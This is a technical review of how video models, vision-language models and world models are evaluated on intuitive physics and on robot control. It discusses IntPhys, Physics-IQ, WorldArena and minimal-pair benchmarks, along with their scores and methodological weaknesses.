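*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, which did well on Physion. Both models learned by predicting the features of missing parts of videos.

Without any training on the tests, V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated benchmark, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses film of real objects. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only slightly higher than untrained networks.

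The comparison with the vision-language models is not quite fair, because Garrido and colleagues counted a failure to choose as an error. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to choose in about 10–15% of cases, for instance by answering that both videos were plausible. Forcing it to guess would have raised its score by about five to seven points, still far behind V-JEPA on IntPhys.

It is also unclear how much of V-JEPA's performance comes from predicting abstract features. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) later reported that Nvidia's Cosmos scored 85% on IntPhys. The paper classes Cosmos as a pixel predictor because it works in a compressed format designed for reproducing pictures. Cosmos trains directly on predicting the future, whereas VideoMAEv2 learns to fill in gaps, so VideoMAEv2's failure may have more to do with that model than with predicting pixels.

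V-JEPA's near-perfect score depends heavily on having matched pairs. On the object permanence clips, its average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones. Surprise varied by more than that from scene to scene, with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016, but comparing two matched clips cancels this variation. When V-JEPA had to rate clips one at a time, using the highest surprise in each clip instead of the average, its error rates on the three blocks of the private IntPhys test rose from below 1% to 19%, 22% and 30%. People did slightly worse on single clips, with error rates of 24%, 26% and 38%.

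Garrido and colleagues argue that "core knowledge" of objects, which some psychologists think humans are born with, does not have to be built in. V-JEPA has no built-in notion of an object, yet a version trained on only 128 hours of unique video, replayed many times, got more than 70% of the pairs right for every property.

That argument works for permanence, continuity and shape, but is much weaker for solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through one another. Solidity is also part of infants' supposed core knowledge, yet on GRASP, V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at solidity or collisions. It also failed InfLevel-lab's solidity and gravity tests, but those require remembering an earlier clip that shows how a container has been altered, and V-JEPA can only process three or four seconds of video at a time. Garrido and colleagues suggest that contact between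 objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects to understand it.

### IntPhys 2

With IntPhys nearly solved, Bordes and colleagues built a harder version with photorealistic scenes. It tests four principles:

- **Permanence:** objects continue to exist when out of sight.
- **Immutability:** objects keep their shape and structure.
- **Continuity:** objects move smoothly through space and time.
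- **Solidity:** objects can't pass through one another.

Each scene again has four clips. In one scene, a silver ball rolls straight down a path, which is impossible if it passes through a brick but possible if there is no brick in the way.

In every scene, something goes out of view, either behind an object or because the camera turns away. The clips last about ten seconds, and objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests. Three people rated each clip for plausibility after watching ten ordinary clips, and the human score is their majority vote.

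| Accuracy | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Even these low scores overstate the models' ability. On the main set, Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. They ran models on the held-out set only once. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% on that set, or 97 of 172 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The models that predict video compared matched pairs, which is easier than judging clips one at a time, as people and the vision-language models did.

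Bordes and colleagues suggest that memory is a likely cause. V-JEPA processes 16 frames at once, so it has to skip frames to cover a long disappearance, which makes the motion jerky. Realistic scenery and moving cameras can't fully explain the low scores, because V-JEPA 2 scored only 54% on the easy scenes, which contain plain coloured shapes, and the models were also close to chance when the camera stayed still.

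Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the easy scenes, at 64%. Much stronger vision-language models have appeared since.

### What models hold inside

A model's internal features might distinguish possible from impossible events even if its prediction error and generated videos don't. Two studies from June 2026 tested this using the same approach as Physion, freezing the models and fitting readouts to their internal features. The readouts were fitted on clips labelled possible or impossible.

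In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three diffusion video generators, WAN, CogVideoX and LTX. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a video remains. The researchers ran this process backwards, from an existing clip to noise, in 100 steps. This let them record the approximate internal states the generator would pass through while producing that clip. They then fitted a linear classifier to each layer's states, using 60% of the clips, and tested it on the rest.

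A classifier using WAN's states was right on 81.3% of single clips, averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel. The same kind of classifier reached 71.4% with V-JEPA 2. With the compressed video that the generators take as input, accuracy was only 50%, so the generators must have computed the useful information themselves. A thrown ball's starting position could also be recovered from the states almost exactly, and its starting speed fairly well.

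Running WAN backwards in 20 steps instead of 100 reduced the classifier's accuracy from 82% to 57%, even though WAN could still reconstruct the clip with only a mild loss of quality. On IntPhys 2, all the models tested, including V-JEPA 2, scored only about 55% to 68%.

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared versions of V-JEPA and VideoMAE with the LTX generator. They trained readouts on 151 IntPhys 2 scenes, used 51 more to choose settings and tested on another 51. A scene counted as correct only if both possible clips received higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scoring would get one scene in six right, or about 17%.

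| Scenes ranked correctly on IntPhys 2 | Linear readout | Readout that compares moments in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% |
| LTX | 49.7% | 48.4% |
| Guessing | 17% | 17% |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about which kind of model holds the most physical information comes from the choice of readout. Esmati and colleagues averaged each layer's features over the whole clip before classifying them. With that kind of readout, LTX was also slightly ahead of V-JEPA in Punzo and colleagues' results, but it fell well behind when the readout could compare different moments. Averaging evidently destroys information that V-JEPA and VideoMAE carry in the sequence of features.

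There is good evidence that a model can encode more about which events are possible than its prediction error shows. In one of the better runs by Punzo and colleagues, a readout on V-JEPA 2 classified 83% of single IntPhys 2 clips correctly, whereas a smaller version's prediction error had picked out the impossible clip in only 57.5% of pairs. Unlike the prediction-error test, the readout was trained on labelled examples, and it may have learned what violations tend to look like in these scenes. Its score fell to about chance in a control with random labels. This rules out that the readout was powerful enough to succeed with any labels, but not that it learned superficial cues that correlate with the true ones.

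Shuffling the frames gives more reason for caution. VideoMAE's result in one run fell from 76% of scenes to 53%, still about three times the chance level, and V-JEPA 2.1's did not change at all. Some of the information therefore doesn't depend on the order of events. (Shuffling did more consistent damage on the study's other dataset, made of minimal video pairs.)

There is weaker evidence that video generators encode more about physics than their videos show. Esmati and colleagues cite other studies in which generated videos break physical laws, but they did not check whether WAN makes such errors in situations where its internal states distinguish possible from impossible events. Because a network can encode information without using it, they also added noise to one layer at a time while the model generated a video. Noise in WAN's early layers reduced plausibility most, although possible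 and impossible events were easiest to distinguish from the states of its middle layers. But they measured plausibility with their own classifier, so this is only partial evidence that the generator uses the information.

### Comparing generated video with film

Researchers can also test video generators more directly by having them continue a filmed experiment and comparing the result with what really happened. Motamed and colleagues created Physics-IQ for this purpose in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). It has 66 experiments covering solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism, such as toppling dominoes or a teapot turning in front of a mirror. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles each time.

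Each film lasts eight seconds. The model receives a description and either a stretch of the first three seconds or only their last frame, then generates the remaining five seconds. A program marks where the picture changes from one frame to the next in both the generated video and the film, then measures how well the marked areas overlap in place, in place and time, and in place and amount of movement. It also measures the average difference between the two videos' pixels.

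Even a repeat of the same experiment never matches perfectly, so the score divides each overlap by the overlap between the two filmed takes. The highest score on the original benchmark by June 2026 came from overlaps of 43.9%, 33.9% and 33.9%, where the two takes overlapped by 66.4%, 53.2% and 56.9%:

(43.9/66.4 + 33.9/53.2 + 33.9/56.9) / 3 ≈ 0.63

Yuan and colleagues hold the record with a system that uses V-JEPA 2 to steer a video generator towards plausible results. Its reported score was 62.6 out of 100, after a small deduction for pixel differences. A model would score 100 if its video matched the film as closely as a second take does.

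The first models tested, which included Sora, Runway, Pika and VideoPoet, showed very limited physical understanding. The visual realism of a model's videos had little to do with their physical accuracy. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish smooth transitions between frames from consistency in the world the frames depict.

### What the audit found

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) reported that the Physics-IQ benchmark had been measuring several things besides physics. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear descriptions, some of them factually wrong and others missing something the model needed. One described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate how fast the ball was moving. A model that starts from a single frame can't see speed, so it had to guess.

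They rewrote the descriptions, made the existing instruction not to move the camera more explicit, and added that the scene contains only what is described. This last change was necessary because models sometimes generate events that the description doesn't mention. When the prompt described a rubber duck sitting on a table, Wan 2.2 had generated a hand that reached in and touched the duck.

Fifty-nine videos, some of them also among the 69, contained movement unrelated to the experiment, such as a piece of apparatus turning. The program had been giving models credit for reproducing this movement, so Rädsch and colleagues removed the movement from the comparison.

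They also changed how the score combines experiments. The original score adds up the model's overlaps across all experiments, then divides by the total overlap between the two takes. The new one does the division for each experiment and averages the results. Suppose the two takes overlap by 80% in one experiment and 20% in another, and a model reaches 40% and 20%. The original method gives 60/100, or 60%, because the first experiment has four times the weight of the second. The new method gives 50% and 100%, for an average of 75%. The new score also gives pixel differences a quarter of the total weight, up from almost none.

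| Score out of 100, average of four runs | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third when movement unrelated to the experiments no longer counted. It lost about four points, more than any other model, so part of its lead had come from that movement. Changing how the score combines experiments raised every model's result but did not change the ranking.

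Sora 2's score doubled from 12.7 to 25.3 when only the descriptions changed, largely because its videos had less camera movement. Its low original score mostly measured how well it followed instructions. With the original descriptions, Sora 2 had scored 42.8 in October 2025, shortly after its release, but only 13.5 that December. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but don't explain it. OpenAI may have changed the service, in which case a commercial model's score can go out of date even without a new version.

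The Verified scores of 25 to 35 leave a lot of room for improvement, but bad physics may not explain all of the lost points. A generated video can be physically reasonable and still lose points because it differs from the real recording. The score also doesn't measure whether quantities such as energy and momentum are conserved.

### Possible events and actual ones

Unlike Physics-IQ, a plausibility test does not require a model to produce a specific outcome. A row of dominoes may fall to the end or stop halfway because one stands slightly too far from the next. Both events are possible, so neither counts as an error in a violation-of-expectation test, and a system could pass every IntPhys pair without being able to tell which would happen. V-JEPA 2 had the highest main-set score of any model on IntPhys 2, yet its readout was right on only 58% of Physion's domino clips.

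Judging plausibility helps even less with choosing what to do. V-JEPA predicts only from observed video and can't take an action as input, although researchers have since used V-JEPA 2 to plan robot movements. In PHYRE, every allowed ball placement leads to a physically possible result, so even a perfect detector of impossible events wouldn't help choose where to put the ball.

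## Do physics scores predict what a robot can do?

Nobody knows yet how well a physics score predicts a robot's success, because researchers have rarely measured both for the same models. The clearest figures come from *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It found only a weak correlation, based on just six models, between the quality of a model's videos and its success at planning a robot's movements.

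Robots are part of the motivation for both PIQA and Physion, but neither test includes one. A robot has to work out where things are from noisy sensors, predict what its own movement will change, and correct itself when the result differs from its prediction. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots, simulated agents and world models. In 113 of them, a system acts and either succeeds or fails. Another 43, including Physion and Physion++, score predictions or answers without action. Only four turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result.

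### From a prediction to a movement

A robot with a world model can try out movements before making them:

1. The robot takes a picture of the scene and generates several candidate sequences of movements.
2. The world model predicts the result of each sequence.
3. A scoring rule compares each predicted result with the goal.
4. The robot makes the first movement of the best sequence, takes a new picture and starts again.

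Suppose a robot has to push a cup to a mark 30 cm away, on a table that ends 10 cm beyond the mark. The robot considers three pushes. Its world model underestimates how slippery the table is, so the cup slides one and a half times as far as predicted.

| Push | Predicted slide | Predicted miss | Actual slide | Actual miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 20 cm | 10 cm | 30 cm | 0 cm |
| Medium | 24 cm | 6 cm | 36 cm | 6 cm |
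| Hard | 28 cm | 2 cm | 42 cm | Off the table |

The robot chooses the hard push because it has the best predicted result, but it turns out to be the worst option. If the cup slid only 5% farther than predicted, the hard push would still be the right choice. An error matters for control if it changes the ranking of the options, and an average prediction score does not measure that.

Smaller steps make the same error less harmful. If the robot limits each push to a predicted 10 cm, the first push actually moves the cup 15 cm. The robot sees from the next picture that 15 cm remain, and a second push of the same strength brings the cup to the mark. But when the robot plans many steps ahead, it bases each prediction on the one before, and *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) warns that small errors can accumulate until control fails.

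### V-JEPA 2 on real arms

*V-JEPA 2* used this loop on real robots. It froze the video encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. This network predicts the features of the next picture from the current picture, the arm's position and a movement. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no information about which task the arm was doing or whether it succeeded.

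A person sets the task by supplying a picture of the goal. The system searches for movements whose predicted result has features closest to those of the goal picture, using the same kind of distance that measured V-JEPA's surprise. The search draws random sequences of movements, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences close to them and repeats. The arm makes the first movement, of at most about 13 cm, and the system plans again.

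The team tested it in two labs that did not appear in the training recordings, with ten trials per task in each. The arm reached the target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up the object and put it somewhere else in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Picking up an object includes grasping it, so the higher scores on the longer task show how imprecise results from so few trials are. People also did part of the planning for the longer task by supplying two pictures of intermediate goals, and the system moved on to the next goal after a fixed number of steps.

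Two comparison systems also did well at reaching, which involves moving an empty gripper, so that task hardly separates good models from bad ones. The differences appeared when the arm had to handle objects.

A model can be bad at long predictions and still be useful for controlling a robot in short steps. V-JEPA 2's weak result on Physion's domino clips, obtained with a smaller encoder, did not predict that it could control a robot arm. Physion requires a model to predict a whole chain of events with no chance to correct itself, while controlling the arm requires looking only a short way ahead, with a new picture after every movement.

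### Better answers, better grasping?

*PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 vision-language models on 10,002 multiple-choice questions about images and videos. The questions cover the properties of objects, their positions and motions, conditions such as lighting, and events such as collisions. GPT-4o scored highest of the models, at 49.5%, compared with 95.9% for people and 25% for guessing. Much stronger models have since appeared.

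The researchers then tested whether better physical understanding helps a robot, using a simulated arm controlled by a system called MOKA. In MOKA, a vision-language model marks where to grip and move, and other software turns the marks into movements. GPT-4o ran the arm unaided, then with PhysAgent, which adds depth estimates, object detection and a store of physical facts. For a third version, they trained the model on part of PhysBench.

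| Average over five tasks | GPT-4o alone | With PhysAgent | Trained on PhysBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 52% | 66% | 76% |
| Failure in reasoning | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| Failure in execution | 22% | 24% | 20% |

The largest gain came on a task about force, where success rose from 20% to 50% with PhysAgent and 60% with training. Nearly all the improvement across the five tasks came from fewer reasoning errors. The arm still failed to carry out about one in five good plans, so even perfect answers would not have raised success much above 80% with this controller.

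This is good evidence that physical knowledge can help a robot, because the experiment changed what the model knew without changing the arm. It is weaker evidence about PhysBench scores. The success rates are all multiples of ten percentage points, which suggests only about ten attempts per task. Training on the same number of questions unrelated to physics would show how much of the gain came from general practice with pictures. Only GPT-4o controlled the arm, so the experiment doesn't show how closely PhysBench scores correlate with robot success across models. The correlation might well be modest, because *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can answer PhysBench questions from the wording without using the video.

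### Does seeing the future help an agent choose?

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests many world models in the same planning loop. One program proposes several plans, the world model generates pictures or video of each plan's predicted result, and another program uses these to choose or revise a plan. In the four types of task, all simulated, an agent has to identify a partly hidden object by moving around, find where someone took a photograph, answer questions about a building after exploring it, or operate a robot arm.

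| Task | Without a world model | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the spot in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions (score out of 100) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Robot arm, vision-language model proposing plans | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Robot arm, weaker program proposing plans | 24.0% | 44.7% |

The first two tasks show clear gains, but they involve little physics. The rooms stay still, and the world model mainly has to predict how they look from another position. The arm tasks depend on contact, friction and the movement of objects. When the stronger program proposed plans for these tasks, the best world model raised the success rate by two percentage points, or four successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be luck. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difficulty of modelling contact and the arm's own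 motion.

The weaker program gained almost 21 points, which only brought it level with the stronger program working without a world model. Prediction seems to have helped it discard bad plans, which the stronger program proposed less often. Some of the gain may also have come from the program that chose between plans. To separate the two effects, researchers could run that program without the predictions.

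Making more predictions also helped one model identify objects. Its success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when its average rose from 3 predictions per attempt to 11.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. They measure controllability by how closely the predicted picture matches what the agent would actually see after an action, which is the prediction a planner needs. They report that controllability correlates positively with success at identifying objects, but they don't give a coefficient. SVD, a video model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 61.0% on this task after training on movements in similar simulated rooms. Wan2.1, with 14 billion parameters, makes attractive videos but reached only 58.3% without that training.

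One exception was Runway Gen4, a commercial video generator that scored highest, at 64.8%, even though it had no such training and took instructions only as text. A strong general video model can evidently make up for crude controls, at least when nothing in the room moves.

### Good videos and poor plans

Shang and colleagues tested 14 world models on videos of a two-armed robot. They combined 16 measures of video quality into one score, then compared it with human ratings and with the models' performance in two practical uses. In the first, each model generated examples for training a robot policy, the program that chooses a robot's movements. In the second, the model planned the movements itself.

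| Compared with the video score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Human ratings of the videos | 0.825 |
| Success of a policy trained on generated examples | 0.600 |
| Success at planning movements | 0.360 |

The evidence for this decline is limited because the results for the two practical uses cover only six models and two simulated tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. With six models, a measured correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9. TesserAct also has the same two success rates, 1% and 35%, in both uses. This may be a coincidence, but if it is a copying error, correcting it could noticeably change a correlation based on six models.

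The video score also mostly measures things other than physics, such as sharpness, visual appeal and the amount of movement. Only two of its 16 measures concern physical behaviour. One is a vision-language model's rating of how realistically the robot interacts with objects, and the other is how closely the arm follows its recorded path. Shang and colleagues do not report how these two relate to planning, but in their published figures each has a correlation of about 0.2 with a model's average planning success, which is as uncertain as the 0.36.

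The planning test also seems to lack the correction step that helped V-JEPA 2. As Shang and colleagues describe it, the model receives an instruction and the first picture, and the simulator then carries out the resulting sequence of movements. They still call the test closed-loop, which means that the system responds to the results of its actions. A small early mistake could make the plan fail even if the model would have recovered after receiving a new picture.

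The comparison model, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and an instruction directly into movements. After training on recorded demonstrations, it succeeded in 77% of attempts with the bottle and 66% with the bell. The best results from the world models were 20% with the bottle and 35% with the bell. Direct control was clearly better in this test, but the models also differed in design and training, so the results don't show how much prediction itself helps or hurts. π0.5 dates from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the robot models of late 2026.

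A world model may be more useful for testing robots than for controlling them. Shang and colleagues trained five versions of the robot policy π0.5 on different amounts of data and let each act inside a world model instead of the simulator. Success rates inside CtrlWorld closely tracked those in the simulator, while those inside Cosmos-Predict 2.5 did so less well. Both models overestimated how often the robot succeeded. CtrlWorld could therefore help developers rank policies, but not estimate how often a policy will succeed.

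CtrlWorld also followed the recorded arm paths more closely than any of the other 13 models. This match between a measure of physical accuracy and practical usefulness is encouraging, but it covers only two world models.

### From simulation to real footage

Apart from the V-JEPA 2 trials, all these robot tests ran in simulators, as do PHYRE and Physion. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do equally well on simulated and real scenes. It used filmed tabletop experiments on balance, levers and inertia, and two-dimensional simulations of the same principles. It compared the two directly for scenes about an object's centre of mass.

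| Accuracy on centre-of-mass questions | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 35.0% |
| o4-mini | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | 32.5% | 40.0% |

The commercial models did much better on the real scenes than on the simulations, although people usually worry that success in simulation will overstate success in reality. Mak and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training images look more like a real tabletop than a stylised drawing. Some open models did slightly better on the simulations, but all the scores are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 questions per setting. DeepSeek-VL2's difference would then be a single question, compared with 14 for GPT-5.

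Across the nine models compared, real and simulated scores correlate at only about 0.2, so a developer who chose a model by its simulated score could easily have picked the wrong one for real scenes.

Video generators showed the opposite pattern, with six of the seven doing better on simulated scenes than on real ones. Mak and colleagues measured how well the outline of the generated object overlapped with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match, and no generator scored above 0.19 on either kind of scene. A simulated score can therefore be too high or too low, and no fixed correction will turn it into a real-world score.

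A robot also faces differences that pictures do not show. Its motors respond with a delay, its sensors drift, and the friction of a real table varies from place to place. A model that answers equally well on both kinds of footage could still fail when a real arm carries out its plans.

### Why test offline at all?

PAI-Bench (2025) uses real-world videos instead of simulated scenes. *PhysAI-Bench* (Ferrag, Debbah and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having 2,808 items in three parts: generating videos, generating them under given conditions, and understanding them. It covers driving, robotics, industry and everyday human activity. But no robot acts in any of the three parts, so a model could do well by describing a robot's movements without being able to choose them. Ferrag and colleagues mention no comparison between PAI-Bench scores and robot success.

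Offline tests such as this one are cheap, break nothing and give every model the same items. They can also be much larger than robot trials, which makes their scores more precise. A success rate of 65% from 20 robot trials has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, while a score near 50% on PhysBench's 10,002 questions has a margin of about one point. With robot trials alone, a developer would need hundreds of attempts to detect a modest improvement.

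Benchmark scores can also show where a failure comes from. Ferrag and colleagues point out that a robot may recover from a bad decision, or make a good one and fail because a tool or a connection breaks. They converted conversations from simulated drone missions into 10,178 multiple-choice questions about what to do next, each showing only what was known at that moment. On 500 questions held back for the final test, the best of 29 models, GPT-5.3, scored 52%. The PhysBench experiment supports their argument, because overall success alone would not have shown that training improved the robot arm's plans but barely changed how it carried them out.

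The main objection is that a precise score may measure the wrong thing. Asking ten thousand questions reduces the effect of luck but does not show whether the score is related to a robot's success. Offline tests also do not measure a robot's ability to correct itself, which can make up for poor predictions, as in the example of the cup. Nor do they measure failures of execution, which more physical knowledge would not fix.

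Jena and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks cannot show whether world models help robots. They want researchers to test a robot that predicts and one that reacts without predicting on the same tasks, and to compare them separately for each ability. They expect prediction to help most when objects are hidden or a task has many steps. They count 11 of the 160 benchmarks as already comparing the two approaches, but this seems too high because the 11 include *CoPhy* (2019) and *ComPhy* (2022), which they also class as tests without action.

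Existing benchmarks may be enough to find out how well offline scores predict a robot's success. According to Ferrag and colleagues, developers increasingly test physical AI models on both offline benchmarks, such as PAI-Bench and Physics-IQ, and robot benchmarks, such as RoboArena. If developers published both kinds of result for a few dozen models, anyone could calculate the correlations with far less uncertainty than with six.

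## How can physical reasoning be told apart from shortcuts?

Even if offline scores predicted robots' success well, they would not show how a model gets its answers. This matters when an object or layout is unlike any in the test, because a method that relies on familiar cases can fail there without warning.

### Three ways to judge a seesaw

Suppose a 30-kilogram child sits two metres from the pivot of a seesaw, and a 40-kilogram child sits one metre from it on the other side. There are at least three ways to work out which side goes down. One is to run an approximate simulation, imagining how the plank starts to turn. Another is to apply a rule: multiply each child's weight by their distance from the pivot, and the side with the larger result goes down. Here that is the lighter child's side, by 60 to 40. The third is to rely on familiar cases, in which the heavier child usually goes down,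 but that gives the wrong answer here.

If the children sat at equal distances, all three methods would agree. Recognising familiar cases becomes a shortcut only when it leaves out something the outcome depends on, in this case the distance. Researchers can often detect this without looking inside a model, by changing something relevant and checking whether the answer changes with it, or by changing something irrelevant and checking that the answer stays the same.

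### Do people simulate?

Psychologists disagree about how much people rely on simulation. According to *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, a dominant theory is that the brain makes inferences by building and running models of the physical world. The main evidence comes from studies like Battaglia and colleagues' work on block towers, in which a noisy simulator reproduced people's ratings, including some of their mistakes.

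Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who study commonsense reasoning in AI, argue that simulation can't fully explain how people reason about the physical world. A simulator needs a fairly complete starting state, while people often reach firm conclusions from very little information. If someone puts marbles in a jar, screws on the lid and shakes it, anyone knows the marbles are still inside, even without knowing where each one is. A simulator would have to compute hundreds of collisions to reach a conclusion that follows from a simple rule about closed containers. Davis and Marcus also argue that supporters of the simulation theory have tested it mainly on tasks that suit it.

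People make errors that a good simulator would not. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* describes a well-known error in which many people expect an object that has been moving along a curve to keep curving, when it would go straight. But it adds that later work attributed such errors to how the experiments were set up, or found them compatible with getting around in the world effectively.

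In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed participants videos of physical scenes and asked them to rate the likelihood of either one event or a combination of two events. Participants consistently rated the combination as more likely than one of its parts, although a combination can't be more likely than either part alone. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

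The result is hard to reconcile with the simulation account. Suppose that a person imagines a scene 20 times, and the ball hits the wall in 12 of the runs. It can then hit the wall and land in a box in at most 12 runs. If people ran a fresh set of simulations for each question, chance could produce the wrong order, but the single event would come out ahead at least as often. People may still simulate the scene but convert the results into ratings badly, or the mention of the box may lead them to imagine particular runs. In either case, the ratings aren't simple counts of simulated outcomes.

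*Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* calls the debate unresolved and cites experiments in which people relied on an efficient but inflexible link between what they saw and how they responded. *When it all falls down* defines the "mental physics engine" by what it produces, such as predictions and inferences about past causes, and allows that it could work by simulation, rules or a mixture.

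Matching people's scores, or even their errors, therefore doesn't show that a machine simulates anything, because people may use shortcuts too and different methods can produce the same answers. *Life and Understanding* raises a similar doubt about the simulation theory itself, questioning what a physics engine that successfully imitates people would reveal about the brain. Four kinds of test give more direct evidence about what a model's answers depend on.

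### Pairs with opposite answers

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) introduces MVP, a set of 55,000 multiple-choice questions about videos from nine sources, including robot recordings and older intuitive-physics tests. Each video is paired with a nearly identical one that has the same question but the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Guessing independently on two-option questions would succeed on 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5). A model that relies on the wording or the background gives the same answer for both videos, so it gets no credit.

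People got both videos right in 92.9% of pairs, and the best open model did so in 40.2%. Scoring each video separately could have made that model look much better. If it got one video right in each pair it failed, its accuracy on single videos would be about 70% (40.2 + 59.8 / 2).

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both kinds of scoring. Its 600 video pairs test whether models understand how events unfold in time, and only some involve physics. Each pair comes with two questions, and the right answer to each flips between the videos. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed to tell these two videos apart.

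| Accuracy on *TimeBlind* | Single answers | Same question right for both videos | All four answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-Video (7 billion parameters) | 57.8% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 30.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 58.5% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 60.2% | 48.2% |
| People | 99.3% | 98.8% | 98.2% |

LLaVA-Video did better than guessing on single answers but worse than guessing on pairs. The two figures imply that it gave both videos in a pair the same answer about 79% of the time. The share for Gemini 3 Pro was 32%.

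Requiring several correct answers at once also works for longer explanations. In *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives pictures from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with balloons and pendulums, and must work out which hidden controls were used at each step. GPT-6.1 Sol was right on 83.7% of one-step questions and got every step right on 68.0% of six-step questions. With an independent 83.7% chance at each step, it would have got only about 34% of the six-step questions right (0.837⁶). Its mistakes must be concentrated in certain episodes or types of apparatus, so it seems to follow the whole process reliably in the rest. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 60.5% on one-step questions to 21.5% on six-step questions.

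Pairing videos cancels only the cues that both videos share, so other shortcuts can remain. Punzo and colleagues turned part of MVP into yes-or-no judgments of plausibility and trained readouts on V-JEPA's features. A readout that could compare different moments got 95.0% of pairs right, while a linear one got 47.5%. The 95.0% is not comparable with the best open model's 40.2%, because the items were a filtered subset and the readout had learned from labelled examples. As on IntPhys 2, the readout may have learned what impossible clips tend to look like. Punzo and colleagues claim only that the models are sensitive to plausibility, not that they can reason about physics in general.

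### When the laws change

A model that has learned how things fall on Earth can answer many questions about a video without using the video. For *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the physics in their simulator. They altered friction, bounciness, air resistance, or the direction or strength of gravity, or added a force that pushes moving objects sideways. Some scenes combine two changes, and others keep Earth's physics.

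In one item, the model has to choose which aspect of a video differs from normal physics: the direction of gravity (the correct answer), surface friction, the strength of gravity, or nothing. In another, it has to calculate the height of a bounce divided by the height of the one before. On Earth, each bounce is lower than the last, so the ratio is below 1, but here it is 1.69. Height is proportional to the square of speed, so the ball must leave the floor 1.3 times as fast as it arrives (1.3² = 1.69).

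Zhang and colleagues report how often models answered that nothing had changed when something had. Combining this rate with their other results gives the share of normal scenes each model recognised as normal.

| Model, with video frames | Normal scenes: answered "normal" (right) | Altered scenes: answered "normal" (wrong) | Altered scenes: named the change (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91% | 64% | 21% |
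| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 10% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14% | 5% | 53% |

Qwen3.8-27B is biased towards familiar physics. It answered "normal" for 95% of the altered scenes without seeing any frames, and still did so for 64% when shown the video. A test containing only normal scenes would have hidden this bias, because the model would have scored 91%.

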